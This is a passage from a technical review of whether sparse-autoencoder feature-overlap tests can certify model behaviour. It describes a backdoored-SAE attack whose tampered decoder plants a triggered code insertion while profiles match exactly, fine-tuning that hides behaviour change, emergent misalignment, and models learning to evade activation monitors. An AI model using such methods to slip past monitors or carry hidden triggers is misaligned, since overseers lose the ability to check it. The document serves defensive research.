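A developer who wants to detect harmful requests could also train a linear probe on the activations, without an SAE. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison that led it to give SAE research a lower priority. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

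Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using single SAE features did worse, and those using five or more came close but still lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the linear probes did. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations narrowed the gap without closing it. The researchers had expected SAE features to do better on these prompts, because a classifier that uses a handful of meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

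Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts that the SAE represents separately. Or the model may have such a concept that the SAE failed to learn. The reconstruction also loses some information, since probes trained on ĥ did slightly worse than probes trained on h. Their wider doubts also came from other disappointing results, including those from attempts to steer models and remove knowledge from them.

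Other comparisons found similar results. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on activations, even with scarce data or noisy labels. For images, *SwordBench* (2026) found that a classifier trained on SAE features consistently did worse than linear probes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a score of 0.998 out of 1 for a linear classifier on the original image representation, against 0.897 for the best combination of SAE features. The linear classifier received more supervision from labels, so that gap overstates the SAE's disadvantage.

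These results matter for overlap tests because a trained classifier, unlike an overlap test, can learn which features are relevant and how to weight them. If the classifier misses harmful intent that is present in the activation, an overlap score is unlikely to catch it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that the encoder is partly at fault. In experiments with known underlying features, SAE features failed to isolate a label when concepts appeared in new combinations, while methods that computed a separate sparse code for each input did almost perfectly. The SAEs often activated the wrong set of features, which is what an overlap test compares. Linear probes on the activations also failed on new combinations, so they are not a safe default either.

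The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better, because the DeepMind experiment also assumed that classifiers generalize better when they use only a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is important to detect, and that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts.

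Another comment on the DeepMind post is more relevant to overlap tests. The model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition, so an SAE that captures the model's concept could do worse on the benchmark and still be better at predicting whether the model will refuse. The commenter proposed testing SAEs on the model's future behavior instead of on human labels. This is a good reason to run the behavioral test before treating the probe results as decisive, but it isn't evidence that SAEs would pass.

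Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse at acting on concepts someone has already specified, but argue that they are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team found an example in its own project. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the classifiers, and doing so probably helped the linear probes as well.

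Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained classifiers on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Classifiers on SAE features lost less accuracy on the real messages than those on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the SAE-based ones. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons why its result differs from DeepMind's: the larger difference between training and test data, its smaller SAE, the Japanese text and the need to classify individual tokens. A smaller language model trained specifically for the task did as well or better.

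Goodfire was reporting on its own product, and the users weren't trying to hide their addresses from the detector. SAEgis also did better than its non-SAE baseline on unfamiliar data, but that baseline compared averages and was not a trained probe. SAE features can evidently help a detector handle ordinary changes in its inputs, but neither result shows how the features would perform against someone trying to control them.

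## Changed models and changed autoencoders behind a familiar profile

A tested profile is recorded from one model using one SAE. Developers often fine-tune or compress a model after testing it, and they may download an SAE that somebody else trained. After such a change, a new input can still match a tested profile, but the match may no longer help much in predicting what the model will do.

### An SAE with an altered decoder

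*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a tampered SAE. The attacker changes only the decoder, leaving the language model and the encoder, which computes the feature profile, unchanged.

They tried this on three models writing short programs. The tampered SAE was meant to make the model add a line that prints "Hello World", a harmless marker that the prompts never requested. The models never added this line with the original SAE or without an SAE. With a tampered SAE, they added it to at least half of their programs, whichever layer the SAE was attached to.

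| Model | Programs with the marker, median across layers | Lowest and highest layer | Change in loss recovered (points) | Largest rise in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 84.2–98.6% | 0.0 to +0.4 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 66.9–95.0% | −16.3 to −1.1 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 50.4–97.8% | −0.5 to −0.2 | 2.8% |

Ahlers and colleagues ran two standard checks of SAE quality at three layers per model, shown in the last two columns. Loss recovered is 100% if the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from its own activations, and 0% if it predicts no better than with the activation removed. At these nine layers, the marker appeared in 85.6–98.6% of programs, while the average number of active features changed by less than 0.008.

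The scores on Gemma and Llama would give a user little reason for suspicion. Qwen is the exception, especially at layer 19, where loss recovered fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. A user could spot that drop by comparing it with the original SAE's score, but 60.5% would not stand out on its own, because the untouched Qwen SAEs scored from 21.5% to 76.8% at the three layers.

The quality of the programs was not a strong sign of tampering either. Compared with the original SAE, the tampered one lowered the median share of coding tasks solved by only 1.4 points on Gemma and 0.4 on Qwen. On Llama it raised the share by 12.2 points, but the original SAE had already cut that share from 67.6% with no SAE to a median of 20.1%.

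Ahlers and colleagues also made SAEs that were meant to insert the marker only when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, not 2023. At layer 6 of Gemma, this worked on 98.6% of tasks with no false triggers. Most other layers were much less reliable, and the median success rate was 9–14% on the three models. Where the trigger does work, testers who never use it will record normal behavior.

### Why the profiles match exactly

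An overlap test at the altered layer cannot detect this attack. The encoder reads an activation h that depends only on the text so far and on the model's layers up to that point, and the attacker has changed neither. The code z is therefore the same as it would be with the original SAE, strengths included. What changes is the reconstruction passed to the later layers. Writing W′_dec and b′_dec for the altered decoder, the difference is

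ĥ′ − ĥ = (W′_dec − W_dec) z + (b′_dec − b_dec).

Later layers turn this difference into a different choice of token. Until then, the text is the same with either SAE, so the profiles at this layer match at every position, including the one where the model's behavior changes. The overlap ratio and the Jaccard index are both exactly 1 there, and neither a stricter threshold nor a comparison of feature strengths would detect the change. The profiles can diverge only after the first different token, because the encoder's input then comes from different text.

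A second, trusted SAE at a later layer might expose the attack, since it would read activations that the altered decoder had affected. Ahlers and colleagues did not try this.

The attack works only if the SAE's output goes back into the model, as it does when a defense runs the model on reconstructions. A developer who only reads the profile never uses the decoder, so the model behaves normally. Adding the reconstruction error back, as the CC-Delta defense does, would also cancel the attack if the error is computed with the same altered decoder. But the altered decoder could still distort any edit to the features.

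An overlap test that only observes the model is therefore safe from this particular attack. It could still be vulnerable to a supplier who alters the encoder, but Ahlers and colleagues did not test this. For SAEs that do feed into the model, they recommend signed files and behavioral tests of the model with the SAE in place, though they did not evaluate either defense. They tested only one harmless marker on coding prompts, with a single training run per layer, so other payloads might be harder or easier to hide.

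### Reading a fine-tuned model through an old SAE

Two of the three SAEs in these experiments were trained on base models, which have had no training as assistants, but Ahlers and colleagues attached them to the chat versions. Researchers often do this to avoid training a new SAE, and they have mostly justified it by checking how well the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations.

The results of those checks are mixed. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that substituting the reconstruction at one layer raised the prediction loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one, though the second test may have been easier. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps. It found that on the instruction-tuned version, an SAE from the base model worked about as well as a new one, except at the deepest layer. By contrast,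 *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that links images and text, made the old SAE's reconstructions collapse.

The feature profile may change even when the autoencoder still reconstructs activations well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran six base models and their chat versions on identical text and compared the features active on the same tokens. They focused on tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the text depending on layer depth.

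On these tokens, the Jaccard index between the base profile and the chat profile ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, or an overlap ratio of 0.18 to 0.67. At a threshold of 0.70, the same text's profiles from the two models would therefore not match. The average over all tokens is probably higher, because Galichin and colleagues left out tokens whose activations had stayed similar. Yet switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3% to the variance that the old SAE left unexplained. A developer who checked only reconstruction would have little idea how much the profiles had changed.

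*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar mismatch when Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned separately on four tasks. The table compares the direction of the model's internal state on the same test examples before and after training, with 1 meaning no change.

| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
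|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations moved more than a reader might guess from these numbers. A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16°, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. A difference that large can push many features across their thresholds. Chopra gives no baseline for unrelated text, so it is hard to judge how similar 0.96 is.

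These scores depend on feature strengths, so they can't be converted into overlap ratios. Chopra used only one small model and didn't measure how much its answers to the test examples changed. Still, the codes on the logical inference task drifted throughout training, so tested profiles may need replacing even after modest fine-tuning.

A mismatch of this kind is mostly inconvenient, because the overlap test rejects inputs it should accept and the developer has to run more behavioral tests. The greater danger is a model whose behavior changes while its profiles stay the same. In principle, fine-tuning only the layers above the SAE can easily produce such a model, because every profile stays unchanged while the later layers can use the same activations quite differently.

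Ordinary training usually changes the earlier layers too, though perhaps only slightly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems with rewards for correct answers. To make features comparable over time, they trained one SAE per layer on activations from the original model and all its later versions. The largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

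Meanwhile, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%. An overlap test at layer 6 would probably have missed most of this change, although a change in average strength only roughly indicates a change in overlap.

Reading a later layer might not solve the problem. At layer 27, most of the change was in about ten features, mostly those for formatting and calculation steps. When Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations, 60% of its answers came out in the required format, so a few features were enough to reproduce the main effect of training. If an input has 100 active features and ten of them change, the overlap ratio is still 0.90.

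### Whether features keep their meaning

Researchers who use one SAE before and after fine-tuning usually assume that each feature still represents the same concept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, citing the Gemma Scope paper. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 math examples and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change in the SAE codes. Math performance fell when they deleted the features that had changed fastest, but not when they deleted random ones.

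Zhang and colleagues then used SAE features to predict which subjects fine-tuning would affect most. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes in test scores at above 0.7. This is good evidence that the features are related to the subjects. But the predictions use only the original model, so their success does not show that the features keep their meaning in the fine-tuned one.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the assumption more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow area such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting a bank robbery to someone who needed money. The researchers applied the same SAE before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most.

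The researchers then checked what these features did by adding or subtracting their directions in the model's activations. For ten of them, adding the direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The one they called a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. These ten features evidently had similar effects in both versions of the model, but an overlap test would rely on every active feature, and nobody has checked the other two million in this way.

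The same experiments suggest that SAE features can be very good indicators that a model has changed. The most relevant features were so consistent that their average increase on a single prompt could separate the misaligned models from the others. But a developer would need to know which features to watch, because an overlap score gives those features no extra weight.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features but changes when they activate, which could explain how features keep their meanings while profiles change. They listed the 64 features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the base Gemma 2 2B model, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists.

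The chat model's features also mattered more for refusal. Galichin and colleagues combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat direction reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base direction reduced it only to about 70%. A developer who recorded profiles before safety training would therefore have missed most of the features that later controlled refusal, even if every feature kept its original meaning.

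### Pruned models

Developers also compress models by pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero. They often do this after studying the full model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, removed half the weights from four models and checked whether the original SAEs still worked.

The study compared three pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda and SparseGPT also account for the activations that each weight acts on, so they disturb the model's internal state less. The table shows averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, where SAE performance dropped most.

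| Score | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well reconstructions preserve predictions | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| How often unrelated features take over from the expected one (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| How well deleting features removes a misleading association | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| How selectively deleting a concept's features affects that concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

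The first row compares the pruned model's predictions with and without the SAE. A high score means that the SAE can still reconstruct the pruned model's activations, even if the pruned model no longer behaves like the original.

The scores in the last two rows measure the effect of deleting features, for example to stop a classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession. Magnitude pruning lowered these scores by 57% and 79%. The other two methods lowered them by 21–39% and left the first row almost unchanged.

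The contrast with the second row is the most worrying result for an overlap test. The score in that row comes from a spelling task, in which a feature for words beginning with S, for example, should activate on those words. The score changed fairly little, so these features seem to have kept activating in roughly the right places, while deleting features had much less of the intended effect. A profile records where features activate, so it could look familiar even if the features no longer affect the model in the same way. But the two measurements involve different features, and Gupte and colleagues did not measure how much the profiles themselves overlapped.

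The pruned models also predicted text poorly. With half its weights removed, Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 141 under SparseGPT and 212 under Wanda, meaning it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among that many options. Neuronpedia's figures for the full model correspond to a perplexity of about 19, although on different text. A developer would probably notice damage on that scale before relying on any profile. Pruning 25% or 40% of the weights also affected the middle layers most but did less harm overall.

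### Whether a model could learn to look familiar

Some training methods keep features stable on purpose. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to measure how far each feature drifts from its value in the original model, and limits that drift so the model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. This may well preserve useful behavior, but a matching profile is weaker evidence of unchanged behavior when training has directly encouraged the profile to stay the same.

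Training can also produce a misleading match in more ways than an attacker who can only write prompts. Many different activations share the same code, but prompts can probably produce few of them. Changing the weights changes which activations a prompt produces, so the test can no longer rely on that limit. It is mathematically possible for a model to reproduce a tested profile while computing something else, but whether training would ever produce such a model is an empirical question.

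The closest evidence concerns monitors that look for a particular concept in a model's activations. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that language models can learn to evade such monitors, including ones they did not encounter in training. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that off-the-shelf models failed to evade monitors when asked. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found partial success on simple tasks.

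Developers can't infer how an SAE overlap test would fare from either the success with trained models or the failure with untrained ones. Passing an overlap test sounds considerably harder than avoiding a concept monitor, because a model would have to reproduce most of the features of some tested input instead of just hiding one concept. A model that hides a concept might fail the overlap test if hiding it activates features that never appeared in testing. But if the concept accounts for only a few features, the model could hide it and keep nearly all of its original profile. To find out, researchers would have to measure the overlap between profiles before and after a model learns to hide something.

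## Shared features with different effects when no one is attacking

An overlap test can also fail when nobody has tampered with the text, the model or the SAE, because a feature may affect the model's output differently on two inputs that both activate it. Researchers have studied this mostly by removing or strengthening features and measuring what changes. None of them ran an overlap test with a threshold and counted its mistakes, so their results show why the test can fail but don't give an error rate.

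### Removing one feature in many contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent a feature's effect is. They used Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs at layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For two contexts that activate the same feature, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the first context and replace the layer 12 activation with the SAE's reconstruction.
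2. Finish the run and record the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.
3. Run it again with that one feature set to zero in the SAE's code.
4. Subtract the logits in step 2 from those in step 3 to get the effect of removing the feature.
5. Repeat all this for the second context and compare the directions of the two effects.

Both runs use the reconstruction, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't distort the comparison.

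At layer 12, removing feature j always changes the activation along the same line. It subtracts z_j d_j, where z_j is the feature's strength and d_j is its direction in the decoder. Later layers turn this into a change in the logits, which for a small change is roughly

Δ ≈ −z_j J d_j.

The matrix J gives the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of the activation. It depends on the rest of the prompt and on the activation being changed. Two inputs with identical profiles have the same z_j and d_j but can have different J, so removing the same feature can shift their outputs in different directions.

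Hoang and colleagues expected this to depend on what a feature does. In their terms, borrowed from programming, a value-like feature carries fixed information, such as a link to Paris, and a pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word that followed it.

They looked for pointer-like features using four tasks that depend on the prompt: copying from a repeated sequence, applying labels that the prompt attaches to certain words, following rules about made-up words, and translating words after a few examples. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across different prompts. For value-like features, they trained a mask to select the features needed to change which country the model assigns to a city.

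The table combines the three SAEs and leaves out features with too few usable contexts. It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task it was selected for.

| Effect of removal across contexts | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few directions, or another simple pattern | 3 (1.3%) | 2,058 (19.4%) |
| Spread over many directions | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
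| No pattern that the method could classify | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |

Hardly any feature of either type had one consistent effect. Value-like features more often had effects that varied in a limited way, especially in the TopK SAE, where the effects of 36.3% varied along a few directions. However, most features were in the last row, and Hoang and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to those features. They also studied only one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

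A model may be processing inputs in the same way even when the effect is scattered. For example, copying "apple" and copying "car" are the same operation but raise the probability of different words. So step 3 of the overlap test may hold while step 4 fails, if a developer expects the same operation to produce similarly safe output. A developer can tell from copying features that a model is copying, but whether the result is harmful depends on what the prompt gives it to copy.

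### Overlap between tasks and languages

Some pointer-like features were active on several tasks. Hoang and colleagues compared the sets selected for each task and found the highest Jaccard index, 0.40, between sequence copying and word labeling in the TopK SAE. Those sets contained only five and nine features, with four in common. The highest index was 0.36 for Matryoshka BatchTopK, a related design, and 0.13 for ReLU. These sets leave out most of the features active on any one input, so the scores aren't comparable with an overlap test's threshold.

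Removing the nine TopK features selected for word labeling cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features had a larger effect than removing controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. These results support using shared features to recognize what kind of task a model is doing, though the two tasks with the most overlap still had different rules and correct answers.

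An and colleagues found less overlap between English, Chinese and Arabic when they ranked features by causal score than by frequency. They calculated the causal score by multiplying a feature's activation by the sensitivity of the output to it. Features with high scores were often not the most frequently active ones. Performance could still be similar across languages. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 49.0% of questions about relative positions correctly in English and 47.5% in Chinese.

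An and colleagues give no figures for the overlap between languages and don't say whether they used one SAE for all three or trained a separate one for each. Separate training alone would reduce the overlap, because independently trained SAEs learn partly different features. But it should do so under both rankings, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

The languages looked more alike in the frequency ranking than in the causal ranking. A profile is closer to the frequency ranking because it records feature activity. A developer who tested a model in English and found similar profiles in Arabic could therefore overestimate how much of the English processing carries over to Arabic.

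### Features that help on one dataset and hurt on another

Language models often do better when the prompt includes a few worked examples, but some examples help more than others. In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features associated with helpful examples. For each of 64 questions, they sampled 32 sets of examples and compared the sets in pairs. For each pair, they recorded which set improved the model's score for the correct answer more and which features were more active with that set.

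They did this separately for four datasets: news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotions in conversations. On Gemma 2 2B, they selected 1,024 features per dataset, half with the strongest positive association with helpfulness and half with the strongest negative association. Some features had opposite signs on different datasets. The last column shows how often this would happen if each sign were decided by a coin flip.

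| Datasets that selected the feature | Number of features | Mixed signs | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 497 | 44.1% | 50% |
| Three | 64 | 60.9% | 75% |
| Four | 4 | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The share of features with mixed signs would rise down the table even if the signs were random, since each extra dataset is another chance to disagree. The signs were only slightly more consistent than chance. Features selected on exactly two datasets had the same sign on both 55.9% of the time.

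These signs are only associations, because Hao and colleagues did not test whether the features caused the improvement. A feature could, for example, get a positive sign only because it tends to be active in longer prompts. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the removal experiments, but it supports the same conclusion, that a familiar feature can accompany good performance in one setting and bad performance in another.

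Hao and colleagues also found that the feature weights transferred well between datasets. Using weights learned on one dataset to choose examples for another gave an average accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 77.3% for weights learned on the same dataset. This is poor evidence that the features play the same role on each dataset, because the method uses only the size of each weight, not its sign, and so works even if a feature's role reverses. The method also includes ordinary similarity between SAE codes. In a test without that component, randomly chosen features did nearly as well as the selected ones, with 72.1% accuracy against 73.5%.

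### Labels, strengths and combinations

A label can describe when a feature is active without describing what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by adding multiples of a feature's direction to a model's activations. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", based on the texts that activated it most. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer.

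Strengthening the feature to +500 made the model begin to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at +1,000 the disclaimers disappeared completely. They should have become more frequent if the label described the feature's effect. In Gemma 2 2B, setting a similarly labeled feature to −200 made the model replace the disclaimer with a collective "we".

The Gemma result is easier to interpret, because only a minority of Qwen's answers at +500 were fully coherent. Qwen's activations on the prompts had an average norm of about 1,577, so a push of 500 is nearly a third of their usual size and may produce activations that ordinary text never would. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with this style of answer and found no other coherent switch. These examples don't show that such switches are common.

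An overlap test ignores labels, but if it also ignores strengths, it will treat a feature's different effects at different strengths as the same.

Suppressing several features together can also have effects that suppressing one alone does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three Qwen features associated with philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact. Suppressing all three often left grammatical sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. A strict detector flagged this in 7 of 72 completions. It flagged only 6 of 2,400 when the researchers changed the activations by about the same amount in random directions, so the damage depended on which directions they changed.

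This kind of suppression subtracts a fixed vector even when the features are inactive, so it differs from having three fewer features in a profile. The result still casts doubt on scores that count each feature separately, because the effect of changing one feature depended on what happened to the other two.

### Similar components with different wiring

A list of active features also omits how they are connected. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines connections between larger components of GPT-2: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Chen and colleagues treat each path from one component's output to another's input as an edge in a graph, and search for a small set of edges that can do a task with all the other edges cut.

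The main task was to read a sentence about two people and predict which of them receives something. The search found two sets of edges that both achieved 100% accuracy:

| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with all other edges cut | 100% | 100% |

The two mechanisms shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The overlap between their nodes was substantially higher, so a list of components makes the mechanisms look much more alike than a map of their connections does. An SAE profile also lists components without their connections, although its features differ from GPT-2's heads and blocks.

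The search method affects both figures. Chen and colleagues penalized reusing edges from the first mechanism when searching for the second, so the 4.1% figure shows that two working mechanisms can differ this much, but not that they usually do. The search didn't penalize reusing nodes or favor mechanisms with few nodes, so each mechanism could include a large share of them. This makes a high node overlap less surprising.

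However, the penalty doesn't fully explain the low edge overlap. In 20 searches without it, each from a random starting point, only 20 of the 6,560 edges used in any run appeared in all of them. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did. These results are not directly comparable with the 4.1%, because requiring an edge to appear in all 20 runs is much stricter than comparing two mechanisms.

Another search method found more consistent mechanisms when its criterion was stricter. The lowest Jaccard index between two runs was 0.06 when the set of edges only had to perform the task, and 0.34 when it had to reproduce the model's full next-token probability distribution. Some of the apparent variety in mechanisms may therefore come from requiring the edges to reproduce only a small part of the model's behavior.

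Chen and colleagues also found three edges that achieved 86.7% accuracy alone. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. As with the three Qwen features, each edge's importance depended on which others remained.

The result shows that similar components can be connected in different ways, and that different connections can produce the same behavior. A test that required matching connections could therefore reject inputs on which the model would behave as expected. The result does not directly show an overlap test failing, because both mechanisms exist in the same model and give the same answers to the same prompts.

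### When shared features account for the answer

A feature can be related to a concept without affecting what the model says about it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how much a linear probe for truth relied on each feature's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

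They then removed features from the model's activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. The gap was smaller in repeated tests with 23 features, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The first group should have had some advantage anyway, because the researchers chose it partly for its influence on the answer.

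Activation strengths helped the researchers find influential features. The 16 features chosen by combining probe weights with activation strengths flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 chosen by probe weight alone. This gives some support to overlap tests that record activation strengths, although the researchers also had a probe for the concept they cared about.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for shared features. The researchers tested five models on four sets of math, logic and science questions to see whether the models use the same features when they answer directly and when they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. For each question, they used the same SAE to read the features at the answer position in both runs. Then, in the direct run, they removed the features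 that had been active in both and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

Removing the shared features lowered the probability nearly as much as removing the same number of the strongest features, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect. For Qwen3-8B on a set of logic questions, removing the shared features caused a drop 96% as large as removing every active feature did. In another test, the shared features alone were largely enough to recover the answer. Wang and colleagues also checked that the shared features were not just features that are always active or that identify the chosen answer.

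However, the amount of overlap poorly predicted how large an effect the shared features had. Wang and colleagues split the results at the median and found that high similarity between the two codes raised the chance of a high causal effect only from 50% to 54%. That comparison used cosine similarity, which takes feature strengths into account. The Jaccard index, which ignores them, had an even weaker relationship with the effect, and in early layers the relationship could be negative.

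These findings are compatible if the features that determine the answer are usually among the shared ones, and the other features counted in the score have little influence on the answer. This might also help explain why replacing one word with a synonym can remove about 30% of a profile without changing the meaning. A threshold on the score could therefore reject a pair of inputs that share every important feature, or accept a pair that differ on the feature that determines the answer.

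The causal effect of the shared features also varied by layer. It generally peaked in the middle-to-late layers, not the last ones, and in Llama 3.1 8B it differed by as much as 0.3 in answer probability between adjacent layers. A developer would therefore need to know which layers the relevant features act in before choosing where to read the profile.

The experiment also favored shared features because Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. The results are good evidence that shared features can support an answer common to both runs. An overlap test must detect when the behavior will differ, which is harder, and this experiment included no such cases.

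## What happens when other similarity scores are optimized

Few researchers have attacked SAE profiles, but many have attacked other measures of whether a network treats two things alike. For about ten years, they have searched for inputs, or built artificial activations, that score as very similar despite an important difference. Some of the weaknesses they found also apply to an overlap test, and others are specific to the score they attacked.

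### Images that match on a whole layer

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the change, yet inside an image classifier, the activations of an altered photograph resembled those of a completely different one. Earlier attacks had mostly tried to produce a wrong label rather than target the internal layers. According to a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, an image reconstructed from the altered photograph's activations looks like the other photograph.

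Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found such pairs easy to make. They took two images, x₁ and x₂, and searched for the change δ to the first image that minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where R gives the activations just before the final classification. With an ordinary network, the altered image tended to look almost the same as x₁, yet its activations were nearly those of x₂.

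A match at that layer largely determines the output. The classifier's score for class c is w_c · R(x) + b_c, so the scores of two images differ by at most ‖w_c‖ times the distance between their activations. If the new image x₁ shows a dog, the tested image x₂ shows a boat, and the distance is close to zero, the network will classify both as boats. The output is the same for both images but wrong for x₁, which is the second meaning of changed behavior.

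This result also applies to SAEs, because an image that matches all of a layer's activations also matches the profile from any SAE attached to that layer, except for features very close to their thresholds. An attacker might be able to use the same search on vision-language models, since they accept images. Text is harder to match because an attacker cannot adjust it in tiny steps.

If a new input matches the original's full state, the model must produce the same output, so the only possible failure is that this output doesn't suit the new input. If only the feature profile matches, the output can also change.

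### Inputs that people cannot recognize

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, without requiring the altered input to resemble a second natural image. A model metamer is an artificial input whose activations at a chosen layer match those of a natural input. The term comes from vision research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart.

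They generated metamers from over a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories, such as dogs and airplanes. People could still recognize some metamers from early layers. Those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Results were similar for two speech networks on a task with 793 words. Training had made these networks insensitive to differences that people consider essential.

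Feather and colleagues also found that if other networks could recognize a metamer, people usually could too. This suggests that much of what makes metamers unrecognizable is specific to the network that produced them, and that some of it could be avoided.

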